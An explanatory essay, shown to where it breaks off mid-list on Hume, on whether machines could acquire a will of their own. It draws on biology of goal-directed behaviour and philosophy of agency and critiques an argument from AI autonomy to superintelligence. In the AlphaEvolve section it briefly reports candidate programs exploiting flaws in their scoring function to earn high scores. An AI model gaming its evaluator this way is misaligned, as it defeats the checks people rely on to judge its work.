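# Could machines acquire a will of their own? Evolution, autonomy and the step from AGI to superintelligence

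## What volition means and how the argument runs

Volition is the capacity to form aims and to start and steer action because of them. Humans have it, and many other animals have at least some of its components. Whether a machine could acquire it is a question for philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence (AI) research. The answer matters for AI forecasts because some writers expect a machine with its own aims to start improving itself without waiting for people. Their reasoning often begins with evolution, which produced creatures with desires from matter that had none. If evolution could do this, perhaps engineers or a similar process could do it again in a machine.

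Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and splits it into ten equally weighted abilities, including mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. Having goals of one's own is not among the ten, so a machine could earn full marks without having any. The paper does include planning as a part of reasoning, but defines it as devising a sequence of actions towards a specific goal, which an examiner can supply.

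A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used this definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to rule out IBM's computer Deep Blue, which could only play chess, and the scientific community, which is not unified enough to count as a single intellect.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earn a higher numerical score, called a reward. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, learned this way by playing huge numbers of games against itself and tracking wins and losses. The system finds its own moves, but people decide what counts as winning. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning in general.

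A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) working in a loop with memory and tools, so it can act over many steps. *The Shadow Self* (2026) calls the model the agent's "reasoning and decision-making core". If a user asks the agent to buy a cinema ticket, it may look up showtimes, read reviews, recall what the user liked before and then pay, even though the user didn't spell out any of those steps.

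### Five meanings of "a will of its own"

A robot vacuum cleaner that drives back to its charger when its battery runs low has a will of its own in one sense but not in others. Much confusion comes from treating these senses as the same.

The robot pursues a goal. If someone puts a chair in its way, it goes round. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, see little reason not to call such a machine an agent. They compare it to a sponge larva, which has only the precursor of a nervous system but can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a spot on a reef to anchor. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but its movement can be explained without reference to a task. They treat agency, the capacity to act towards goals, as a profile of seven capacities that vary by degree: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to options, choosing,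 planning, learning from surprises, and doing all of this without outside control. The robot scores low on most of them, but above zero.

Initiative, which means starting an activity that no present stimulus or instruction calls for, is harder to find in the trip to the charger. The battery reading prompts the trip, which makes it more like a reflex. In *The psychology of volition*, the neuroscientist Chris Frith (2013) defines voluntary behaviour, as an outside observer would see it, as behaviour that the immediate surroundings do not determine. A volunteer told to press whichever key they like acts more freely than one told to press the left key when a red light comes on. By this measure even insects have some volition. A puff of air makes a cockroach run, but does not fix the angle at which it runs. Foraging animals sometimes leave a known source of food to see what else is around.

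A robot that left its charger on no schedule, to look into a room it had not visited lately, would have a little initiative too. The trouble is that a random-number generator and a few lines of code would produce the same outing, and Frith notes that models of animal exploration typically include a random element of just this kind. Unprompted activity is therefore weak evidence of wanting anything. (Frith keeps the felt experience of acting separate from all this, since researchers can study it only in people, who can describe it.)

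It also matters who chose the goal. Charging is an instrumental goal for the robot because it helps with cleaning. Cleaning is its final goal, which serves nothing further, and the manufacturer put it there. To set a final goal of its own, the robot would have to give up cleaning, or start guarding the cat when nobody had asked it to and no existing task required it. According to Chai and Railton, people still specify most of the goals of AI systems, such as a driverless car's destination, and the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. Animals, including humans, revise their final goals as well. Robin Hill, who writes on the philosophy of computing, has asked where a machine's goal would come from.

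Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, required more than this of a will. A desire moves its holder to change the world to fit it. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt argued that persons, unlike other animals, also want particular desires to be the ones that move them, which he called second-order volition. Pomona College's course notes on the paper set out his main example, which compares two addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about whether it does. The robot is a wanton at best. A low battery and a dirty carpet prompt it to do different things, and one prompt prevails, but nothing in the machine prefers that outcome to the other. Frankfurt allowed that wantons can be rational, so making the robot cleverer would not by itself give it second-order volitions.

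The last of the five, free will, concerns what causes behaviour. Compatibilists hold, roughly, that behaviour is free if nothing prevents you from doing what you want, while incompatibilists hold that it is free only if things outside your control did not cause it. Supposing the robot wants anything, a compatibilist would say it goes home freely whenever the corridor is clear. An incompatibilist would disagree because engineers fixed its behaviour, though the same reasoning threatens human free will, since people chose neither their genes nor their upbringing. Forecasts about AI can mostly ignore this dispute, because a machine with final goals of its own would act on them whether or not philosophers called its actions free.

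### Two kinds of autonomy

"Autonomy" is a more confusing term than "will" because two research traditions define it differently. Operational autonomy means working for long stretches without human direction, on goals that others may have set. Biological autonomy means that a living thing continually builds and maintains the body it acts with.

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) drew this distinction in *Autonomy*, a review of artificial life, the field that tries to reproduce lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. They called the two kinds behavioural and constitutive. The behavioural notion was very loose, and some uses of it covered even a remotely controlled Mars explorer. The constitutive notion excluded every robot then in existence and most, if not all, artificial agents. Theorists disagreed about whether a computational system could meet it, and several held that none could, even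 in principle.

Charging refills the robot's battery but does not rebuild its wheels, so the trip to the charger only looks like feeding. The robot could sit switched off in a cupboard for a year and still be the same robot, whereas a dog whose metabolism stops is soon no longer a dog in any meaningful sense, because metabolism maintains its body.

Most current writing about AI agents uses autonomy in the operational sense. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems on a five-level scale, from a model that has no influence on what the surrounding program does to a "fully autonomous" agent that writes and runs new code. Their sample code for the top level takes a user's request as its input, so in that example even a fully autonomous agent starts with someone else's goal. They question whether such systems have agency in the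 philosopher's sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further in separating autonomy from ability, treating autonomy as something developers can raise or lower without changing a system's capabilities.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) come from the other tradition. In *OpenLife*, they call today's coding agents "sophisticated automation, not autonomy" because people define and evaluate the agents' tasks. In their view, lifelike autonomy would require an agent to act in ways that contribute to its own continued existence.

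Two researchers could watch the same agent work unattended for a week, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether it is autonomous, because they use the word in different senses. The mistake is to apply a conclusion about one sense to the other. A week of unattended work does not show that a machine has interests of its own, and the lack of a metabolism does not show that it will never do anything its makers did not intend.

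### The argument in four steps

Writers rarely lay out the whole route from evolution to superintelligence. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Volition arose in organisms by a natural process.
2. Nothing in that process works only in living matter.
3. A generally intelligent machine will develop volition, or people will give it volition.
4. A machine that directs itself will improve itself, and will soon become superintelligent.

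The evidence for step 1 comes from biology, mainly from the behaviour of simple animals. In Chai and Railton's sketch of how the process might have gone, even the earliest agents had to solve the problems of surviving and reproducing. Acting on the world gave them feedback they could learn from, and learning produced agents that could handle a wider range of problems. How firm the step is depends on which sense of volition is meant. Frith's cockroaches support it for flexible, internally generated behaviour, but not for second-order volition, which Frankfurt thought non-human animals lacked.

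Step 2 is partly philosophical, so observing animals will not settle it. If wanting depends on biological autonomy, an ordinary computer running ordinary software does not want anything, no matter how it behaves. If wanting requires only goals, feedback and learned expectations of value, systems trained by reinforcement learning already have many of the requirements. It would help to identify which parts of the biological process give rise to wanting and to try to build those parts in something that is not alive.

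Step 3 claims that engineers will install goals in machines or that volition will develop, and the two claims need different evidence. The first doesn't depend on the evolutionary argument. Bostrom expected something like it. He thought a general superintelligence would be capable of "independent initiative" and of making its own plans, but that its designers would specify its original motivations. The claim that volition will *develop* is more ambitious, and testing it requires training experiments and observations of what agents do when nobody gives them a task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents built on two OpenAI models set themselves projects in all six of their runs, while agents built on Anthropic's Opus took up philosophical inquiry in all three of theirs. This looks like initiative, but it is much less clear that it shows a final goal, since the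 study attributes the project-making to a bias towards finishing tasks, which the models probably picked up in training.

Step 4 depends on how much research machines can do and how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Bostrom thought the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), the industry in August 2026 had yet to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. People still selected the research goals and validated the results. Step 4 does not strictly need the other three steps, because a machine with no aims of its own could design a better successor if a company told it to.

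### The argument in use: Prashant Bhushan's article

Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer at the Supreme Court of India, made much of this argument in a 2026 article for the Indian news site The Wire. He expects AGI within one to five years and superintelligence soon after. In his version of step 2, he argues that being biological rather than digital is not a proper basis for attributing consciousness. He uses evolution mainly to explain human emotions, which he thinks a digital mind will lack. His argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, where it relies mostly on the word "autonomy".

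Bhushan's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that he says "autonomously keeps on improving its intelligence". This is operational autonomy. He then cites leading scientists for the view that AI will write and change its own code, which is still operational autonomy and close to the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. But he goes on to define autonomy as the ability to think independently and so to question anything one is told, as a young person questions the morality of their parents. This second sense concerns rejecting or endorsing one's own ends rather than working unsupervised, so it involves final goals and Frankfurt's second-order volition. From this he concludes that aligning a truly autonomous AI with human values is a contradiction in terms.

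The idea of questioning connects the two halves of the argument. Bhushan reasons that a program which alters its algorithms is questioning existing methods, that this leads to autonomy, and that AlphaEvolve shows this already happening. But questioning a method is different from questioning the purpose it serves, and AlphaEvolve does only the first. Its language models propose programs, automated evaluators score them, and the better ones feed into the next round of proposals. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with the system over three months. The user supplies a statement of the problem, a starting program and the function that scores each candidate, and AlphaEvolve cannot modify that function. Candidates sometimes exploited flaws in it, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data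 that produced a high score. Even this is far from youthful rebellion, because the system is still optimizing the score it was given.

The phrase "improving its intelligence" also needs narrowing. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the system sped up one important calculation in the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a real feedback loop and is relevant to step 4. But the gain was in training speed, and people decided both to look for it and to use it.

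If autonomy means only what AlphaEvolve has, Bhushan's contradiction disappears, because a system can work for weeks without supervision towards ends that people chose for it. Even on his stronger meaning, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because some young people question what their parents taught them and keep it. Bostrom found nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal was to serve humanity and which had no wish to revolt. To argue that self-improving programs will lead to machines with purposes of their own, Bhushan needs a reason to think that skill at revising means will lead to revising ends. The reason he offers is that intelligence alone, without emotion, gives rise to curiosity.

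## How goal-directed action arose in organisms

Behaviour leaves few fossils, so biologists reconstruct how goal-directed action evolved mainly by comparing living species. If all members of a group share a capacity, their common ancestor probably had it too. The method has limits because today's bacteria, which have been evolving for as long as humans have, are only an approximate guide to the first cells.

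To identify when goals first appeared, we need a definition of a goal that doesn't assume a mind. Many philosophers of biology look for persistence and plasticity. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) illustrates both with a dung beetle leaving a pile of dung to escape competition from other beetles. The beetle is persistent because it gets away in the end, even if obstacles force it to turn back for a while, and plastic because it gets away no matter where it starts. Organisms met this standard long before beetles evolved.

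### A bacterium climbing a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, swims towards food without a nervous system. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown worked out how it does this, using a microscope they had built to follow single cells automatically. The cells alternated between fairly straight stretches and abrupt changes of direction, which Berg and Brown called runs and twiddles. Biologists now call the twiddles tumbles. Differences in behaviour came mainly from the lengths of the runs, according to the summary of their results in BioNumbers' *Run-twiddle analysis of mutants swimming in a homogeneous, isotropic medium*.

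Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces two of the tracks. A normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, at an average of 21 micrometres a second. A mutant that could not follow chemicals swam almost 50% faster, but it made only one run in 7.2 seconds and had no way to correct its course.

In Berg's own plain-language account, Atlas of Science's *How bacteria swim*, rotary motors turn long, thin filaments that push the cell along. When the motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs. When some of them reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, ending up in a largely random new direction. So the cell can't steer. What it can do is put off the next tumble while conditions are improving, and the chemistry behind this is now well understood:

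1. Receptor proteins on the cell's surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate.
2. Empty receptors keep an enzyme inside the cell active. The enzyme attaches phosphate to a small messenger protein, which drifts to the motors and makes a tumble more likely. When attractant binds, the enzyme quietens down and the current run lasts longer.
3. Other enzymes slowly add chemical tags (methyl groups) to the receptors, which restores their activity even though the attractant is still there. The number of tags therefore lags a few seconds behind the concentration outside. This lag is the cell's memory.

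The chance of a tumble depends on the gap between how much the receptors bind now and how many tags they carry. While the concentration rises, binding stays ahead of tagging and runs lengthen. Once the concentration stops rising, even at a high level, the tags catch up and the cell goes back to tumbling about once a second.

A small bias in run length is enough to carry a cell up the gradient. Suppose, for simplicity, that the cell swims only up or down the gradient, equally often each way, at 20 micrometres a second. If its runs last 1.2 seconds on the way up and 1 second on the way down, it gains on average 4 micrometres every 2.2 seconds, or nearly its own length per second.

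This behaviour is persistent and plastic, so by the dung-beetle standard the bacterium has a goal. But it has no record of where the food is, and it does not compare courses of action. It also responds to the signal rather than to the nourishment. Julius Adler reported in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some food-like chemicals that it cannot digest. If the bacterium wants anything, then, it is hard to say whether it wants sugar or just occupied receptors. Its own condition does have some effect on where it goes, because the species has a separate sensor for its energy supply.

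### Activity that nothing prompts

A bacterium tumbles even in a perfectly uniform liquid. In *Is free will an illusion?* (2009), the neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg gave this as an example of action that is not a reaction. The cell is active without a stimulus, and its receptors only adjust that activity. Heisenberg argued that animals, including humans, work on the same principle and initiate behaviour as well as responding to events.

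Bacteria tumble at roughly random intervals (though later recordings from single cells found some longer-term structure), so their tumbles are no better evidence of wanting than a robot vacuum cleaner's random outings. More interestingly, a brain may produce unprompted behaviour with some order in it.

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues looked for such order in fruit flies. They glued each fly to a small copper hook inside a cylinder, so it could beat its wings but not move away, and a meter recorded how hard it tried to turn left or right. Thirteen flies flew for half an hour each in a blank white cylinder, where nothing they did changed what they saw. Flies in two comparison groups of 13 could rotate the cylinder by trying to turn. One group saw a single stripe and the other an even pattern.

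The flies in the blank cylinder kept making sharp turns. On what the team called the "robot hypothesis", a brain converts input into output and adds some noise. With the input held constant, only the noise should be left, and the intervals between turns should look random. The team tried several versions of this idea:

- If turns came at a constant average rate, like Geiger clicks, very long gaps would be rare. The flies produced too many of them.
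- A rate that itself drifted at random could produce the long gaps. To test this, the researchers shuffled each fly's intervals, which keeps the mix of short and long gaps but destroys their order. Shuffling made a clear difference to the flies' data and no reliable difference to data from a simulated drifting process. The timing of a turn therefore depended partly on earlier turns.
- Finally, they used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, which can describe systems such as the weather where small differences grow, forecast the turning better than linear ones did.

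The team concluded that the fly's brain contains an "initiator", a rule-following mechanism so sensitive to its starting state that nobody can predict it for long. The evidence against plain noise is good, and *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* later re-examined the experiments with measures of complexity and again found low randomness. The evidence for a particular mechanism is weaker, because the team inferred the initiator from statistics and did not find it in the brain. They also built a simulated fly from three linked nonlinear generators, which they could tune to turn like a real fly or to show a real fly's statistical signature, but not both.

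A fly glued to a hook may not behave normally. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) studied walking flies and their attraction to light, which biologists have long regarded as a rigid response. About 70% of the flies in a T-shaped maze chose the bright arm and 30% chose the dark one. After further tests, the researchers concluded that lasting individual preferences and spontaneity both contributed to the flies' choices.

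Björn Brembs, who worked on both fly studies, argued in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2011) that brains evolved to be unpredictable because other animals exploit any regular behaviour. The tentacled snake, for example, twitches its body to startle a fish, whose escape reflex then carries it towards the snake's mouth. Unprompted movement also lets an animal learn which events it can control, which it could never find out if it only reacted. In earlier work from Heisenberg's laboratory, tethered flies that were heated whenever they turned to one side learned to keep turning to the other.

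These flies have initiative, but that doesn't show that they want anything. Even a fly that has learned to avoid heat by turning left may just be repeating what worked. To find out whether an animal acts to bring about an outcome, an experimenter has to change how much the animal values that outcome.

### Wanting the pellet or just pressing the lever

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. Alternatively, past rewards may have trained the rat to press whenever it sees the lever, which psychologists call a habit. An observer can't tell the two apart as long as the rat still wants the food.

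In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson separated goal-directed action from habit by making rats dislike a food. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one kind of food, and also received another kind whether or not they pressed. Adams and Dickinson then paired one of the foods with a drug that made the rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the controls it was the free food. All the rats had therefore eaten both foods and been ill, and the groups differed only in whether pressing the lever had produced the food they now disliked.

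The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food. Those that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than the controls did.

The design is clever because the lever delivered no food during the test. If pressing had still delivered the spoiled food, the rats could have learned afresh that pressing led to something nasty. Since they had never experienced the lever and the disgusting food together, to press less they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. A habit connects the lever directly to the movement, so rats acting from habit would have kept pressing as before.

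Habits persist even when the value of the food changes. Adams found in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses responded to the change, while rats that had made 500 kept pressing regardless. With practice, an animal's goal-directed action can become a habit, much as a commuter on a day off may start driving towards the office. The test therefore classifies a particular action at a particular time, and a failed test does not show that the animal has no goals.

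Dickinson and Bernard Balleine later found that a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food does not automatically press less once it is full. Usually it must first have eaten that food on a full stomach and found it less attractive. They called this incentive learning. It suggests that a rat must learn from experience what a food is worth to it in a given state, and that bodily need does not directly determine what it wants.

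A rat that passes this test comes close to having a desire as philosophers describe it. It has something like a belief about how the world works and something like a desire for an outcome, and changing the desire alone is enough to change what it does. Adler's bacteria, which swam towards chemicals they could not eat, had no comparable belief or desire to revise.

### Two histories of agency

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in *Free Agents* (2023), have both tried to put such findings into a sequence.

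In Tomasello's model, an agent works like a thermostat but has better options for action. The animal has a goal, perceives its situation, and acts to bring the situation closer to the goal while monitoring the result. In his view, bacteria and very simple worms are active but are not agents, because they do not flexibly control their behaviour in this way. He describes four types of agent on the line that led to humans, using living animals to represent extinct ones.

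| Type of agent | Living model | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizards | Pursues a goal with feedback, and can hold back an action that circumstances make unwise |
| Intentional | Squirrels, rats | Imagines possible actions before acting, and chooses between plans |
| Rational | Chimpanzees and other great apes | Monitors its own decision-making, and understands causes and others' aims |
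| Socially normative | Humans | Forms joint goals with others and holds itself to shared standards |

Each step adds a level of control to the existing ones. A lizard stalking an insect decides whether to strike or wait. A mammal has something more like a workspace, where it can consider actions before taking them. Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) found that when rats paused at a fork in a maze, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, represented places ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. At the next level, chimpanzees that have not seen which tube contains food often look inside before choosing, which suggests that they can tell when they don't know something.

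Tomasello thinks unpredictability drove this process. Predators have to make decisions on the spot when prey moves unexpectedly, and animals that compete or cooperate with clever members of their own species have to make more such decisions. This is plausible but hard to test, because each transition happened only once in this lineage and the evidence comes from a few modern species. The sequence also explains little about crows and octopuses, whose flexible behaviour evolved separately.

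In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Kevin Mitchell describes agency as the capacity to act in the world for one's own reasons, and holds that all living things can cause things to happen in this way. Even a bacterium has something at stake because it must keep itself alive, and it combines several chemical signals into one response by the whole cell.

On Mitchell's account, nervous systems first helped larger bodies coordinate their movements. Extra layers of neurons then evolved between the senses and the muscles, so a signal no longer had to trigger a movement. It could instead contribute to a picture of the animal's surroundings, which the animal could use along with its memories and current needs. Sight and hearing made this much more useful because they work at a distance. An animal that detects a predator only by touch has no time to plan, whereas one that sees it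 across a field has several options. Some animals came to simulate their options and choose among them, and humans can also think about their reasons and change them. This last ability is close to what Frankfurt meant by second-order volition.

Mitchell also argues that because neurons are noisy, low-level physical causes don't fully settle what an animal will do, which leaves room for the animal's own reasons to determine what it does. His defence of free will relies on this argument, but the evolutionary account doesn't, since a fully deterministic rat could still compare the two arms of a maze.

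### Whether organisms really have goals

Tomasello and Mitchell could agree on every fact about *E. coli* and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Biologists and philosophers have been arguing somewhat heatedly about the same question.

In 2022 the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh proposed that biology should treat all organisms as agents. They defined agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. By this definition, a plant that grows broader leaves in the shade is exercising agency. They thought the idea would fill gaps in explanations that focus on genes, such as where new traits come from.

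DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, replied that this was "a concept without a research program". Among other things, they criticise the test that the dung beetle passed. Multicellular organisms move persistently towards death from all sorts of starting points, yet nobody would call death their goal. Many also reliably stay in contact with the ground, but this is due to gravity.

Sultan and colleagues excluded such cases by defining a goal as a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains through *adaptive* responses. But it can be hard to tell whether a response is adaptive. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically in the breeding season that they bleed internally and die soon afterwards. This looks self-destructive to a human observer, and only counting offspring can show whether it is adaptive. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that natural selection then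 fully explains the behaviour, and agency adds nothing to the explanation. They would reserve goals in the psychological sense for animals that can represent them, which may exist in only a few lineages. They also reject the idea that bacteria have a little agency and humans a lot. Although birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, it does not help to say that those dinosaurs could fly to a lesser degree.

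Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology at Bristol, has a milder doubt. According to Moss (2024), in *Concepts of Agency*, Okasha distinguishes a range of concepts, from any activity with an internal source to activity that expresses a prior mental intention. Claims that all organisms have agency tend to become more exciting but harder to defend as the concept becomes more demanding. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be no more than "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, the ability to respond differently in different conditions, which biologists have always known about. Why Evolution Is True's *The intellectual vacuity of attributing “agency” and “purpose” to organisms* (2024) makes the same complaint more harshly.

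Sultan replies, also in Quanta Magazine, that DiFrisco and Gawne misread the proposal. She regards agency as a physical outcome of natural processes, without conscious desire or intention, and its presence across living things as a testable hypothesis. This addresses the charge of mysticism but does less to answer Okasha, because what she calls agency could still be plasticity.

The science writer Philip Ball has a better reply to the charge that agency explains nothing. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, he treats agency as something to explain, like photosynthesis, and not as a rival to natural selection. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not why a particular fox gave up halfway across a field. That depends on how hungry the fox was, how far ahead the hare was and whether there were cubs to look after. A theory of agency would describe how animals combine these factors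 and settle conflicts between them. No such theory exists yet, as Ball more or less admits, but research on decisions in rats looks like part of one.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a rule for deciding which things are candidates for having goals. A candidate must be able to keep functioning after being taken out and put back at random somewhere in its normal surroundings. A bacterium would carry on living and dividing. A heart would not, unless a surgeon reconnected it, so any goal belongs to the animal, not the heart. Passing this test doesn't establish that something has goals. Bourrat and Barron also warn that talk of goals can mislead even when it is convenient. Biologists once believed that worker bees existed to serve the queen, which obscured how much the workers control her.

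Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because shiny horizontal surfaces look like water to them. DiFrisco and Gawne argue from this case that selection explains even misplaced behaviour, since it built the mechanism that is now misfiring. That seems right, but selection favoured insects whose eggs ended up in water, and the insects it produced seek out shiny surfaces. It is therefore useful to describe what an animal pursues separately from what its behaviour evolved to achieve.

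The dispute matters less to the evolutionary argument than its tone suggests, because DiFrisco and Gawne, Sultan, and Ball all think that ordinary physical mechanisms, shaped by natural selection, produced whatever goals there are. They disagree about how early in evolution the word "goal" applies. Goals are as old as cells if they need only self-regulation, but much more recent if they require an animal to represent an outcome and value it, as the rats seemed to.

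### What came before brains and what came late

Cells have existed for more than three billion years and nervous systems for about 600 million, so for most of the history of life organisms acted without neurons. They could do more than follow gradients. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, discusses *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to a surface. To avoid an irritant, it may bend away, reverse the beating of the tiny hairs around its mouth, or contract. If the irritation continues, it can let go and swim off. Persistence, a short memory, unprompted activity and a choice of responses (in a thin sense of "choice") all came before brains.

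Small brains like the fly's added structured spontaneous behaviour and faster learning about the effects of an animal's own movements. It is less certain when animals first began to act for outcomes they valued. The devaluation experiments provide firm evidence that rats do so. The capacity may be much older than mammals, but the evidence from other animal groups is patchier. Planning by imagining the options probably came later than simple goal pursuit, if Tomasello's ordering is right.

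The ability to question and replace one's final goals seems to have come last. DiFrisco and Gawne, who doubt that most organisms have goals, accept that humans invent new goals with no direct connection to survival or reproduction, such as winning at games. Whether any other animal has second-order volitions, such as a wish to be less driven by its appetite for a certain food, is unknown, and it is hard to see how an experiment could test for them.

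In the animals for which there is evidence, appetites and aversions came before reasoning about them. Biologists know of no lineage that became intelligent first and acquired desires later. Bhushan's suggestion that intelligence by itself would give rise to curiosity reverses this order. A machine might still develop curiosity that way, since nothing in evolutionary history rules it out.

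## Whether thinking requires or produces wanting

Wanting came before reasoning in animals, but that does not settle how the two are connected. Perhaps nothing can think unless it wants something, in which case any thinking machine would also have desires. Or perhaps a machine that starts out wanting nothing could reason its way to a desire. These claims need separate arguments, because thought might depend on desires without being able to create any.

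### Thought without action

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the weather. These Weather Watchers have sensations, beliefs and hopes. One might see clouds gathering, expect rain and wish for sun. But they have no limbs or voices, and no disposition to do anything. Strawson was arguing against the view that behaviour is part of what makes a state mental, so that a belief, for example, is whatever combines with desires to cause certain actions. If the Weather Watchers are possible, thinking does not require even the capacity to act.

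The Weather Watchers don't quite show thinking without wanting, because they want good weather. If we took away their hopes, they would see clouds and expect rain without minding either way. There is no obvious contradiction in this. But they would presumably lose interest in the weather too, and then it is hard to say why they would think about it, or about anything else. The example is also hard to apply to computers. Strawson argues that conscious experience, rather than intelligence or behaviour, distinguishes the mental, so a program without experience would not be a Weather Watcher however well it forecast rain.

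Strawson went further in *Mental ballistics* (2003), arguing that even in people most thinking is not something the thinker does. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, collects the main passages. In one example, Strawson wants coffee and wonders where the filter papers are, without having decided to wonder. He claims that hard, deliberate thinking works in much the same way. You can set your mind to a problem and keep your attention on it, but after that you are "waiting for content to come to mind". If someone asks you for seven times eight, the answer 56 just comes to mind.

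On this account, thoughts can occur without anyone choosing to have them. Strawson still counts setting one's mind to a problem as an action, so a creature with no will could have thoughts but could not decide to work on anything.

Seli thinks Strawson makes thinkers too passive. Strawson denies that reaching a judgement is an action because we don't directly control what the judgement will be. Seli argues that the few mental actions Strawson does accept would also fail that standard. Seli also distrusts the evidence from introspection, because beliefs about agency can alter how acting feels. People usually judge a deliberate action and its effect to be closer together in time than they really were. Lynn and colleagues found in 2014 that this illusion shrank in volunteers who had just read essays against free will. The experiment involved physical actions, so it is only suggestive, but a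 philosopher convinced that thinking is passive may feel passive while thinking because of that belief.

### Judging and inquiring

René Descartes gave the will a much larger part in thinking. In the Fourth Meditation (1641), he held that the intellect only presents ideas, and that affirming or denying them takes an act of will. He used this to explain error, arguing that the will reaches further than the understanding, so people assent to things they have not clearly grasped. If he was right, a being with no will could entertain the idea that it is raining but not believe it.

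Belief does not seem to be very voluntary. Nobody can decide to believe that it is raining while looking out at a dry street, and Descartes accepted that a clear enough idea leads the will to assent. His theory works better when the evidence is incomplete and someone has to choose between drawing a conclusion and looking further. Christopher Peacocke, whom Seli contrasts with Strawson, defends a similar modern theory in which deciding, judging, calculating and reasoning are all actions. Even if Peacocke is right, this is will only in a thin sense, because affirming that seven eights are 56 does not involve wanting the world to be any different.

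Chai and Railton make a stronger case for a link between thinking and wanting because they start from learning. An agent acts on an expectation, and the result may contradict it, so every action is also an experiment. They conclude that inquiry and agency are each a form of the other. One of their examples is AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they took human input away. Chai and Railton argue that intelligence in nature could not have emerged without enough agency to sustain it, so the two had to evolve together.

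A passive observer would be at a disadvantage. Someone who notices that barometers fall before storms can test whether barometers cause storms by moving the needle, whereas someone who can only watch has to wait for a faulty barometer. But an observer can also draw conclusions from other people's experiments. Chai and Railton don't class AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an agent, because it only predicts. It learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. The biologists were motivated by things like curiosity, ambition or pay, but the program didn't need any such motive. So even if agency and intelligence had to evolve together in animals, a machine may be able to have intelligence without agency if it can learn from creatures that have both.

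McShea (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of goal directedness in thought and action*, claims that all deliberate thought depends on wants, cares or preferences. One reason to agree is that a thinker has to select what to think about, and logic alone doesn't determine which conclusions to draw. If it is raining, it follows that it is raining or Napoleon was Dutch, that it is raining or Napoleon was Danish, and so on for ever. People ignore such conclusions because they find them uninteresting. A chess program also has too many possible moves to examine them all, so it uses a scoring rule to decide which ones to examine.

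Directed thinking needs something to rank lines of thought, and in people, wants do most of the ranking. A scoring rule can also rank them, and whether it counts as a want depends on the test for wanting. But the ranking can come from outside the thinker, as when a program spends a week on a user's problem and takes its ranking from the user's request. Thinking seems to require wanting only in the weak sense that someone must care about the answer, or have cared enough to start the machine.

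### Hume on reason and desire

Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that thought by itself moves nothing, and that only thought directed at some end does. The classic argument for a view like this comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). His target was the idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win, which Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, traces back at least as far as Plato. By "passions" Hume meant desires and emotions, including mild ones. He argued roughly as follows:

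1. Reason does two kinds of work. It compares ideas, as in mathematics, and it traces causes and effects in the world.
2. Comparing ideas moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up an account, but only because he wants to know how much will settle the debt.
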